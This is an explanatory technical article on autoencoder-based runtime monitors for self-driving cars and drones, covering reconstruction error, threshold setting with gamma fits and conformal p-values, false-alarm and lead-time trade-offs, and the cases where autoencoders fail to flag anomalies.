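# Autoencoder-based runtime monitors for autonomous systems: detecting anomalies, detecting uncertainty and predicting failure

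## What is an autoencoder-based runtime monitor?

A runtime monitor (sometimes called a supervisor) watches an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a drone, while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An autoencoder-based monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. Engineers train the autoencoder only on nominal data, meaning recordings of normal operation. It then tends to reproduce familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the difference between its input and output can serve as an alarm score.

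Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran such a monitor, called SelfOracle, on a simulated car. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a neural network trained on recordings of a human driving in sunny conditions, steered the car from camera images. A network like DAVE-2 outputs a steering angle for any image, so a single angle doesn't show whether the image is unfamiliar. The car drove one lap in sun, one in light rain, one in sun again and one in heavy rain at night. On the sunny laps, the autoencoder reproduced the camera images closely. In light rain, its error rose moderately and the car stopped following the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night, the error passed the threshold for raising an alarm and the car drove off the road.

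In this example, the familiar laps are safe and the least familiar lap ends off the road. Familiarity and safety often don't match this closely. Monitors that are very good at detecting unfamiliar images or erratic steering can be noticeably worse at predicting crashes, and this is the central problem with using them for safety.

### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Developers already test these systems before release, often in simulators, where a crash does no damage. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give four reasons why such measures often fall short. A network learns from examples, so there is no well-defined specification to test it against. Its predictions are hard to trace back to causes. Camera images vary in so many ways that nobody can check every operating condition. A network can also be wrong while its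 confidence score is high, so that score is not a reliable alarm.

More testing also does not remove the problem of conditions that nobody anticipated. Stocco and Calzana point out that if developers knew which conditions would disrupt the car's driving, they would put them into the training data. Drones have the same problem. Weather and sensor noise can push them off their intended behaviour even after advanced testing, according to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025), and the law requires commercial operators to keep a human pilot watching, ready to take over.

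A monitor can be a simple rule, with no neural network. For a factory robot that must not hit people, Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The rule works because the laser directly measures the distance it needs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain why this is harder with cameras. Neural networks have no straightforward replacement for interpreting images, so the monitor has no independent measurement to check against, and a rule about the values of individual neurons would be meaningless to a safety engineer. Researchers have therefore turned to monitors that learn statistical patterns from data. But examples of failure are scarce, and public driving recordings such as those from the online school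 Udacity contain no crashes. An autoencoder is a natural choice because it needs only the normal recordings.

### How an autoencoder works

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) traces the autoencoder to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the input (say, a camera image) into a much shorter list of numbers. This compressed representation is called the latent space. The second half, the decoder, produces an approximation of the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the output as close as possible to the input, on average, over the training data.

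An autoencoder's narrow middle layer, or bottleneck, prevents the network from simply passing every value through, which would make copying the input pointless. Michelucci's example uses images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. The copies are imperfect but readable when the bottleneck holds 16 numbers, but with only 8, a 4 comes back as a 9. The bottleneck can't hold every detail, so the network keeps what the training images have most in common.

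The reconstruction error is the distance between the input and its reproduction. SelfOracle uses the mean squared difference over all the values in the image:

e = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one value in the original image, x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the reproduction, and n is the number of values (width × height × colour channels). If the values run from 0 to 1 and each is off by 0.1, the error is 0.01.

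The method relies on the assumption that an autoencoder reconstructs inputs well if they were common in training and badly if they were rare or absent. This is plausible because the code is too short to keep every detail, so it has to represent features that recur. But it is not guaranteed, because training never penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing an unfamiliar image well. The same assumption applies to the variational autoencoder, a common variant that encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point.

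### Early versions

The idea is much older than SelfOracle. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a three-layer neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction to travel. Under certain conditions, the network could steer Carnegie Mellon University's test vehicle along real roads, but it had no measure of how far to trust a given steering command.

A few years later Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, supplied one. He gave the driving network a second set of outputs, 30 rows by 32 columns, and trained it to redraw its own input there while it also learned to steer. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. (Pomerleau (1994), in *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving*, is the journal version.)

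He then tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, like the roads in its training, and became a two-lane street. Reconstruction error closely tracked steering error, the difference between the network's steering and a person's, with a correlation of 0.92. The system drove faster when reconstruction error was low. It also used reconstruction error to choose between networks trained for different kinds of road, and drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

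The impressive 0.92 figure comes from one short drive, where the network steered badly on the same stretch of road that was unfamiliar to it. The result shows that reconstruction error can track mistakes when unfamiliarity causes them. Pomerleau also attributed the success to the network's few hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A larger network trained on more varied data loosens both constraints.

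In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder to detect novel images for a robot that navigated by camera using a deep neural network. When the autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot switched to a safe, more cautious behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it travelled 50% faster than a safe baseline. The method didn't need to assume that a novel image predicted a crash, and a false alarm presumably did little more than slow the robot. Amini, Araki and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, built novelty detection into the driving network, where one encoder produces both the steering command and the latent variables. With SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana returned to a separate autoencoder and used it for the harder task of predicting collisions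 and departures from the road.

### What a monitor can watch

SelfOracle uses only camera images. Superialist, Khatiri and colleagues' drone monitor, uses control output instead. The drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and an obstacle-avoidance module. The autopilot plans waypoints, each with three coordinates and a heading, and the module rewrites any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. Near a difficult obstacle, the rewritten waypoints can become inconsistent, which is generally much easier to measure in the waypoints than in the path the drone flies. That path is available as telemetry, the stream of measurements of the vehicle's own state, such as its position from GPS.

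A black-box monitor uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box monitor also reads internal signals, such as neuron activity in the driving network. Black-box monitors are easier to move from one vehicle to another because they require no changes to the driving network and no knowledge of its design.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation", roughly the system's internal picture of the scene. The argument for monitoring this internal picture is that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the internal features the network normally relies on are inactive. It is less clear whether this helps much in practice. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous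 Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that, on two driving tasks, monitors without access to internal signals predicted errors at least as well as monitors that used them.

### Anomaly, uncertainty and failure

An anomaly is data or behaviour unlike the nominal data, whether or not it is dangerous. Snow is an anomaly for a car that has only driven in summer. Out-of-distribution data come from conditions that the training data did not cover. An autoencoder most directly measures whether data are out-of-distribution, and Dario and colleagues list autoencoders among the out-of-distribution detectors.

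Uncertainty is harder to define. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the environment, either from real randomness or from details that the sensors cannot fully pick up, such as a road behind fog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set contains no night driving. Khatiri and colleagues defined decision uncertainty by its symptoms, which are inconsistent or erratic control commands within a short period, so that they could observe it without looking inside the system. A drone that swings left, then right, then left again in front of an obstacle shows decision uncertainty, whatever the internal cause.

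A failure is a violation of a safety requirement, such as a collision, leaving the road or flying too close to an obstacle. It depends on how the whole vehicle behaves over time, so it can't be determined from a single output. Stocco and Calzana give the example of a 90-degree bend, where a driving network may reasonably choose one steering angle at 60 miles per hour and half that angle at 30. A failure occurs when a series of inaccurate angles ends in a crash. Some monitors predict failures directly. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train a monitor to predict collisions in simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo software.

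Four simulated flights from Khatiri and colleagues show that uncertainty and danger do not always occur together. In each, a drone had to get past two obstacles, and only the position of the right-hand one differed slightly between flights. The researchers counted about 1.5 metres as a safe distance. In the first flight, the drone passed smoothly and safely. In the second, it hesitated and wavered before the gap but still passed safely. In the third, it flew with little or no hesitation but came too close to an obstacle. In the fourth, it wavered and crashed. A perfect detector of decision uncertainty would raise an alarm in the second and fourth flights. As a predictor of danger, it would be right about the fourth flight, but it would give a false alarm in the second and miss the danger in the third.

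Similarly, a network can be right about anomalous inputs and wrong about normal ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images for an image classifier, a network that assigns each image to a category. At a brightness factor of 2, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all of the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also got 6.3% of the original images wrong, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would miss all of those mistakes because it would accept every original image.

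### Precision, recall and lead time

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of target events that the monitor catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods in which the monitor raises an alarm. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it precedes. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of scored periods that contain a target event. The rarer these events are, the more easily false alarms outnumber correct ones.

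An alarm can be correct but come too late to help. Cheng and colleagues report a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before a collision. A monitor in Tesla's driver-assistance system, not known to be an autoencoder, has done much worse on public roads. It should alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which the monitor did not detect the problem in time. In the crashes that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or to alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla later updated the monitor, but the update would have helped in only three of the nine incidents.

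Precision and recall are also hard to interpret without knowing which event the monitor was meant to detect. Superialist reached up to 96% precision and 93% recall for uncertain behaviour, but up to 74% precision and 87% recall for unsafe flight.

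## How is a monitor built, from training data to alarm?

To build SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana collected recordings of nominal driving, trained an autoencoder on them, computed its reconstruction error for every image and derived an alarm threshold from those errors. Once the car is driving, the monitor reconstructs each new camera image, averages the error over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average reaches the threshold. Later monitors follow much the same steps but use different networks and set the threshold in different ways.

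### Nominal data

The nominal data determine what counts as normal. For SelfOracle, the researchers drove ten laps on each of three simulated tracks, in both directions and at up to 30 miles per hour. They collected 124,638 images from three cameras at 10 to 13 frames per second. They then altered 60% of the training images, for example by flipping or shifting them or changing their shadows and brightness. Such alterations make the data more varied but also widen what counts as normal. An autoencoder trained on artificially darkened images will presumably respond less to dusk.

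*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) recommends training the monitor on the same data as the driving network, so that both have the same gaps. Even then, the two networks can generalise differently. The monitor raises a false alarm if the driving network can handle light fog but the autoencoder can't, and it misses a real problem in the opposite case.

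Stocco and Tonella attribute SelfOracle's false alarms mainly to an imbalance in the nominal data. A lap may contain thousands of images of ordinary road and only a few of, say, a bridge. Training minimises the average error, which rare scenes barely affect, so an image of a normal bridge can still have a high error. To correct this, they look for frames where the error is above the threshold but the car is driving well, for instance within 1.5 metres of the centre of the road. They give these frames more weight, retrain the autoencoder and compute a new threshold. In one example, the monitor reconstructs 2,314 frames well and probably raises a false alarm on 26. They keep half of the 2,314 and duplicate each of the 26, so the retraining set has 1,157 ordinary frames and 52 difficult ones.

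The same procedure can update a monitor when conditions gradually change, but it can also make the monitor miss danger. A car can stay near the centre of the road for a while in conditions that later make it crash. Retraining on images from that period would lower the reconstruction error when an alarm is needed.

### The network

Stocco and Calzana compared five networks, four of which reconstruct one image at a time. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer between input and output. The deep autoencoder has five fully connected layers, in which each value depends on every value in the previous layer. The convolutional autoencoder alternates between sliding small filters across the image to pick out local patterns and shrinking the image. It preserves the spatial layout and trains faster than a fully connected network.

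The variational autoencoder adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = reconstruction loss + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder assigns to image x, p(z) is a fixed distribution that all images share, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The penalty discourages the encoder from placing similar images in distant regions of the latent space. The penalty isn't essential for monitoring, since Stocco and Tonella's best monitor was a variational autoencoder trained on squared error alone.

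The fifth network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information forward from one frame to the next. It predicts the current frame from earlier ones, and the score is the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Because it doesn't receive the frame it predicts, it can't copy an unfamiliar image. Other designs use an LSTM as a true autoencoder. In *Fly Aware*, Silverstein, Kathiari and colleagues (2025) trained one to reproduce short sequences of 17 drone measurements, covering attitude, velocity and position. Superialist, the drone monitor by Khatiri and colleagues, also applies an autoencoder to signals instead of images.

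Researchers also have to choose the size of the latent space. If it is too large, the autoencoder may reconstruct anomalies well, so that the monitor misses them, while one that is too small makes the autoencoder reconstruct normal images badly and causes false alarms. Researchers have not agreed on a size. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports that SelfOracle's best variational autoencoder had a latent space of 2 numbers. Stocco and Tonella's best had 16, and an emergency-braking monitor described below has 1,024.

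A more elaborate network doesn't reliably make a better monitor. In SelfOracle's tests, the simple autoencoder performed almost as well as the variational one. Across all possible thresholds, the LSTM separated dangerous periods from normal ones about as well as the variational autoencoder did. But when Stocco and Calzana set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, the LSTM caught 10% of the crashes and road departures, compared with 77% for the variational autoencoder. The LSTM also raised almost no alarms in normal driving, which suggests that its threshold was far too high.

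SelfOracle was fast enough to keep up with a typical camera. In Grewal and colleagues' test, it took 12.8 milliseconds per image without a graphics processor, while a camera at 10 frames per second would produce an image every 100 milliseconds.

### From squared errors to a threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when an image's mean squared pixel error, e, exceeds a threshold, θ. The developer sets θ so that the error of a normal image exceeds it with a chosen probability, ε.

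The simplest way to find θ is to sort the nominal errors and read off the value that only a share ε of them exceed. In the version of their paper published in 2020, Stocco and Calzana argue that this is unreliable, because large errors are rare in nominal data. For any threshold above the largest recorded error, the estimated false alarm rate would be zero, which is too optimistic. They therefore fit a smooth curve that continues beyond the recorded errors. The curve is the gamma distribution, whose density is:

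f(e) = β^α / Γ(α) · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe), for e > 0

The shape α determines how lopsided the curve is, and the rate β stretches or shrinks it. The gamma function Γ(α) extends the factorial to non-integers and makes the total probability equal 1.

Stocco and Calzana chose the gamma distribution because they assume each pixel error follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The sum of squared standard normal variables follows a chi-squared distribution, which is a special case of the gamma. Stocco and Calzana use the more general gamma as an approximation because pixel errors have different variances.

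The fitted values show that this justification is loose. If an image had 30,000 independent pixel errors of equal variance, the shape would be half of 30,000, or 15,000, and e would vary by less than 1% from image to image. But Stocco and Calzana found a shape of 15, which means that e varies by about 26%. Pixel errors are evidently correlated, and some scenes are harder to reproduce than others. The gamma is therefore best regarded as a convenient curve that matched the histogram well.

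The distribution is fitted by maximum likelihood, which selects the α and β that make the recorded errors most probable. This gives β = α/ē, where ē is the average recorded error. There is no such formula for α, so a computer finds it by successive approximation.

The paper reports α = 15 and β = 392 for a variational autoencoder on images from the DAVE-2 dataset. It uses β inconsistently, as a rate in the density (as above) but as a scale, the reciprocal of a rate, in the likelihood. The value 392 makes sense only as a rate, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038. As a scale, it would give a mean of 15 × 392 = 5,880, but the squared error can't exceed 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

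The threshold is then θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(e) is the probability that a normal error is no larger than e. With α = 15 and β = 392, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Share of normal frames above the threshold (ε) | Threshold (θ) | Average time between such frames at 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 0.065 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 17 minutes |

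The square root of e, a typical error per pixel value, is about 0.20 for an average normal image and 0.25 at the 1% threshold. The autoencoder therefore reproduces even normal images only roughly, and the alarm goes off when the error is modestly larger.

Stocco and Calzana mention 0.1% and 0.01% as examples of acceptable false alarm rates, but they report results for 5% and 1% because their monitor caught almost nothing at settings below 1%. At 5% and 1%, the gamma curve is hardly necessary. More than 1,200 of the 124,638 nominal errors lie above the 1% point, so sorting the errors would locate it well. At 0.01%, only about 12 errors lie above the point, and the shape of the curve starts to matter. The curve is also hardest to check there, because the fit depends mostly on the common, moderate errors.

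### What the fit assumes

The likelihood calculation assumes that the errors are independent. At 30 miles per hour and 10 frames per second, the car moves about 1.3 metres between frames, so neighbouring images are nearly identical and have similar errors. The nominal data therefore contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. False alarms also come in clusters. A false alarm rate of 1% could mean one isolated frame every 10 seconds or a continuous 10-second alarm every 17 minutes, and a driver would experience these very differently.

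The fit also assumes that conditions stay the same. SelfOracle's threshold comes from errors on the training images. Training has already reduced those errors, so a new sunny drive may have somewhat higher ones. A separate validation set avoids this. Stocco and Tonella list the largest validation error and the 95th percentile as two common choices for the threshold. The largest error depends on a single image, so one odd frame can make the monitor much less sensitive.

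A threshold fitted on one road may not work on another, even in the same simulator. Stocco and Tonella fitted a separate threshold for each of the three tracks, all in the same sunny weather, and got 318, 326 and 253 (on a different scale from the example above). The highest is 29% above the lowest.

Stocco and Calzana checked their gamma fit on new sunny drives. The variational autoencoder raised alarms in 4.6% of normal 30-frame windows at the 5% setting and in 0.2% at the 1% setting, which they take as confirmation of the fit. But the 5% refers to single frames. If frames were independent and the monitor did no smoothing, a 5% chance per frame would put at least one alarm in 79% of windows. Smoothing and the similarity of neighbouring frames both reduce that number, so a window rate near 5% is only weak evidence that the gamma curve fits. In drives with added rain, fog, snow or darkness,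 the share of safe windows with a false alarm rose to 12%.

### Smoothing and the alarm

A single odd frame usually has little effect on how the car drives, but it can push the error over the threshold. SelfOracle therefore compares the average of the last k errors with the threshold. The preprint doesn't give the value of k.

Smoothing removes false alarms but delays real ones, and a larger k increases both effects. Suppose that k is 10, the camera records 10 frames per second, the normal error is 0.038 and the threshold is 0.056. One bad frame among nine normal ones needs an error above 0.2 to raise an alarm, so most isolated outliers don't raise one. If the car enters fog and the error jumps to 0.07 and stays there, the alarm comes on the sixth foggy frame rather than on the first, as it would without smoothing. In that extra half second, a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 metres.

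Smoothing also changes the false alarm rate, because SelfOracle fits its threshold to single-frame errors but applies it to averages. Averaging would change nothing if the errors in successive frames were identical, but if they were independent, averaging only five would reduce the share above the 5% threshold from one in 20 to about one in 5,000. Real driving lies between these cases, so the false alarm rate no longer matches the chosen ε.

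The remedy is to process the nominal scores in the same way before fitting the threshold. Grewal and colleagues do this by dividing each drive into non-overlapping windows, taking the highest score in each and fitting the gamma distribution to those maxima. They chose the maximum because averages had given less promising results in earlier work. Unlike smoothing, taking the maximum allows a single bad frame to raise the alarm. The threshold has to be higher to compensate, because the highest of ten normal errors is usually well above average. With one-second windows, a 1% setting means one false alarm per 100 seconds of normal driving. They tried settings from 5% down to 0.001%, and SelfOracle performed best at 1%.

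### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without assuming any particular curve. It uses only the rank of a new error among errors from held-out normal data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to a simulated car with an emergency braking system, in which a neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They trained a variational autoencoder on 8,160 images and kept another 2,040 for calibration. For each new image, they compute a p-value:

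p = (number of calibration errors at least as large as the new error) / (number of calibration errors)

If 20 of the 2,040 calibration errors are at least as large as the new one, p is 20/2,040, or just under 1%. Raising an alarm when p < ε is almost the same as setting a threshold at an empirical quantile of the calibration errors.

Conformal theory guarantees that a new normal image raises an alarm with probability at most ε, whatever the distribution of errors and however poor the autoencoder. (The exact version adds one to the top and bottom of the fraction, to count the new image itself.) The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration data and the new data is equally likely. The frames of a drive are not exchangeable, because each image resembles the one before. The number of calibration images also limits how low the false alarm rate can be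 set. With 2,040 images, the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.05%, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% would need roughly 10,000 images.

P-values are easy to use. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes giving factory operators a chart of p-values with a single red line, so that they don't need to understand the variational autoencoder or other model behind it.

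Whether a false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector that sets its threshold at an upper quantile of calibration scores. The detector takes one reading every 10 seconds, and its expected false alarm rate is one in 1,080 readings, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per frame, a camera monitor running at 10 frames per second would raise a false alarm about every 108 seconds.

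Cai and Koutsoukos likewise warn that alarms from single p-values would be too frequent, so they combine several. A variational autoencoder can draw repeatedly from the distribution it assigns to an image and so produce N slightly different reproductions of the same frame. Each has its own error and its own p-value. They combine the p-values into a martingale, which works like the capital of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small:

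M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ b · pₖ^(b−1) db

The number b sets how aggressive the bet is, and the integral averages over all values of b. With b fixed at 0.5, each p-value multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row would multiply it by almost 10 million.

At each frame, the monitor then adds log M to a running total called CUSUM (cumulative sum), subtracts a fixed allowance δ and resets the total to zero if it has become negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. The subtraction brings the total back down after a brief disturbance, but the total keeps growing if the disturbance lasts.

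Cai and Koutsoukos tested this in 200 simulated episodes. In 108, the rain stayed within the range used in training, and in 92 it became heavier. With N and δ both at 5 and τ at 42, the monitor raised 2 false alarms in the 108 normal episodes and detected heavy rain after 17.9 frames on average. Raising τ to 49 removed both false alarms and increased the average delay to 19.8 frames. The monitor detected the heavy rain in all 92 episodes at both settings. The extra delay is small, about a tenth of a second at 20 frames per second, or less than 3 metres of travel at 100 kilometres per hour.

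That result is encouraging, but they chose τ and δ by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same episodes. Drawing more reproductions also slows the monitor. With N = 20, it needs about 75 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

It is also doubtful that the conformal guarantee applies to this design. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the N p-values as independent, but they all come from one image. If a normal image is hard to reproduce, all of its p-values will be small. Something similar happened in one of their examples, an episode with ordinary rain, when the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign badly and the martingale rose until the car had passed the sign. In practice, the low number of false alarms comes from tuning τ in simulation.

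### When frames depend on each other

Where exchangeability does hold, a martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stronger guarantee than a false alarm rate per frame. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), an alarm level of 100 limits this chance to 1%, however long the monitor runs.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this guarantee can fail when the scores are not exchangeable. It studies forecasting models instead of autoencoders. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In simulations without any real change, the guarantee implies false alarms in at most about 3 of 60 runs. They occurred in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast was scored on fresh values, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored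 the guarantee when the scoring model was exactly right. On real data, it reduced the share of sequences with an alarm from about two-thirds to 3–4%, though without a formal guarantee.

Smoothing creates the same kind of overlap. If a monitor averages the last ten errors, two consecutive averages share nine errors. Using only every tenth average would remove the overlap but, at 10 frames per second, would leave only one decision per second. Even that might not be enough, because errors stay similar as long as the scene does.

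Another option is to calibrate on whole runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot failure detector whose threshold changes during a task. The threshold at each time step is the average score plus a margin, both computed from held-out successful runs. Each run counts as one example, so only the runs have to be exchangeable, and the frames within a run can depend on each other. This suits a robot that repeats a task with a clear beginning. It is harder to apply to a car, because the twentieth second of one drive has little in common with that of another.

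For changing conditions, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that adapts its anomaly scores without retraining the underlying model. But adaptation can hide the change that a monitor is supposed to detect. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a forecaster that kept adapting adjusted to a lasting change within one forecast length, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. In the same way, a driving monitor that adapted to slowly thickening fog could stop raising alarms about it.

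Even a valid conformal guarantee holds only on average, as *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) notes for an autoencoder used on a space launcher. In driving, for example, if a fifth of frames show bends, an overall false alarm rate of 1% could mean no false alarms on straight road and 5% in bends.

The thresholds above all limit false alarms in normal operation, but none limits how many dangerous situations the monitor misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead calibrates on 50 unsafe runs, so its guarantee covers the miss rate. This requires recordings of failures, which most developers of autoencoder monitors don't have. With only nominal data, they can set the false-alarm rate but can't control the miss rate, which depends on how badly the autoencoder reproduces unfamiliar images.

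## When does an autoencoder miss an anomaly?

A monitor misses an anomaly when the autoencoder reconstructs it about as well as normal data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal as a reconstruction error that rises steadily as inputs become rarer in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and even the simplest autoencoder can fall far short of it.

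### A linear example

Suppose the normal data are points on the line y = x, all within a few units of the origin, and the latent space holds a single number. A linear autoencoder learns to encode each point as the average of its coordinates, t = (x + y)/2, and to decode t as (t, t). It reproduces every normal point exactly.

The point (100, 100) is far from all the training data. Its code is 100, the output is (100, 100) and the error is zero. The point (1, 0) is close to the training data, but its code is 0.5 and the output is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor would raise an alarm for the nearby point but not for the distant one. The error depends only on a point's distance from the line y = x, not on its position along the line.

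Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that every well-trained linear autoencoder has this problem. Such a network finds the d directions in which the training data vary most, where d is the size of the latent space. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the autoencoder reproduces a centred input x as:

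x′ = x V Vᵀ

Any input a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers, has zero error, because VᵀV is the identity matrix and so a V Vᵀ = cVᵀV Vᵀ = cVᵀ = a. The numbers in c have no upper limit, so some perfectly reproduced inputs lie arbitrarily far from the training data. For camera images the distance is limited because pixel values have a maximum, but that still allows many images unlike any in the training set.

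### Non-linear autoencoders

Autoencoders used in practice are non-linear, usually because their neurons use the ReLU function, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Far enough outside the training data, the set of active neurons stops changing, and the network behaves like a linear one.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders, each with a single latent number, on two-dimensional data that they could plot. The data were 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 points from each of two clusters, or 100 points from a noisy parabola. With one cluster and ReLU neurons, the autoencoder reproduced points in an area far outside the data more accurately than points in much of the area that the data occupied. With two clusters, it also accurately reproduced points in part of the empty gap between them. Networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off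 for large inputs, didn't have the first problem but did have the second.

They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. To see where it would miss anomalies, they measured its reconstruction error on images its decoder generated from points across that space. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of only 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reproduced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for its training images.

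Ordinary anomalies are probably less dangerous than these gaps suggest. The artificial images came from the decoder, so they contained only detail it could produce, while real handwriting always has some that it can't. The fault also didn't appear in every run, because it depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values. Well-reproduced regions sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next, so a developer can't assume that a retrained monitor has the same blind spots as the old one. An adversary who knows the monitor may also be able to produce anomalous inputs that it accepts.

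Real images can also go undetected. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained an autoencoder only on 0s and found that some other digits had lower errors than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set. Any threshold that catches those digits also raises false alarms on about half of the 0s. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, repeated the test with 4s, 5s and 7s. In a random pair of one anomalous and one normal digit, the anomalous one had the higher error 87% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC. It is 0.5 for a useless score and below 0.5 when anomalies tend to score lower than normal data.

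### Distances in the latent space

The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code, 100, is nothing like the codes of the training data. Denouden and colleagues therefore add the distance between codes to the score:

novelty = α · D(z) + β · ℓ, where D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error, z is the input's code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. D is the Mahalanobis distance, the number of standard deviations between a code and the mean. The weights α and β put ℓ and D on a common scale. If the training codes in the linear example have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point (100, 100) has a distance of 100 and is easy to detect.

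The latent distance can't replace the reconstruction error, though. Many different inputs share each code, so an anomaly can have the same code as a normal input. For example, the point (50, −50) has a code of 0, the same as the average training point, but its squared error is 5,000.

Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. With the network size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.86 to 0.91 for the 3s. It made almost no difference for the 1s and lowered the AUROC for the 5s from 0.92 to 0.80.

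Training on one digit also suits the method, because the codes then form roughly one cluster. Suppose the linear example had two clusters of training data, around (−5, −5) and (5, 5). The average code would be 0, so the point (0, 0), in the gap between the clusters, would have zero distance and zero error. Driving data probably contain many clusters, such as sunny and overcast weather, or city and motorway driving. A monitor could measure the distance to the nearest cluster instead, but Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that latent distances and densities don't always work in practice.

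Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a latent-space monitor without reconstruction error on a simulated car. Their β-VAE is a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL penalty by a number β. With β somewhat above 1, a few latent variables carry most of the information about the scene. The researchers varied the rain in some training scenes and the brightness in others, and kept the 5 of 30 variables that changed most. The score is the average KL divergence between these variables and a standard normal distribution. The monitor then processes the score with the same kind of p-values, martingale and running total that Cai and Koutsoukos used.

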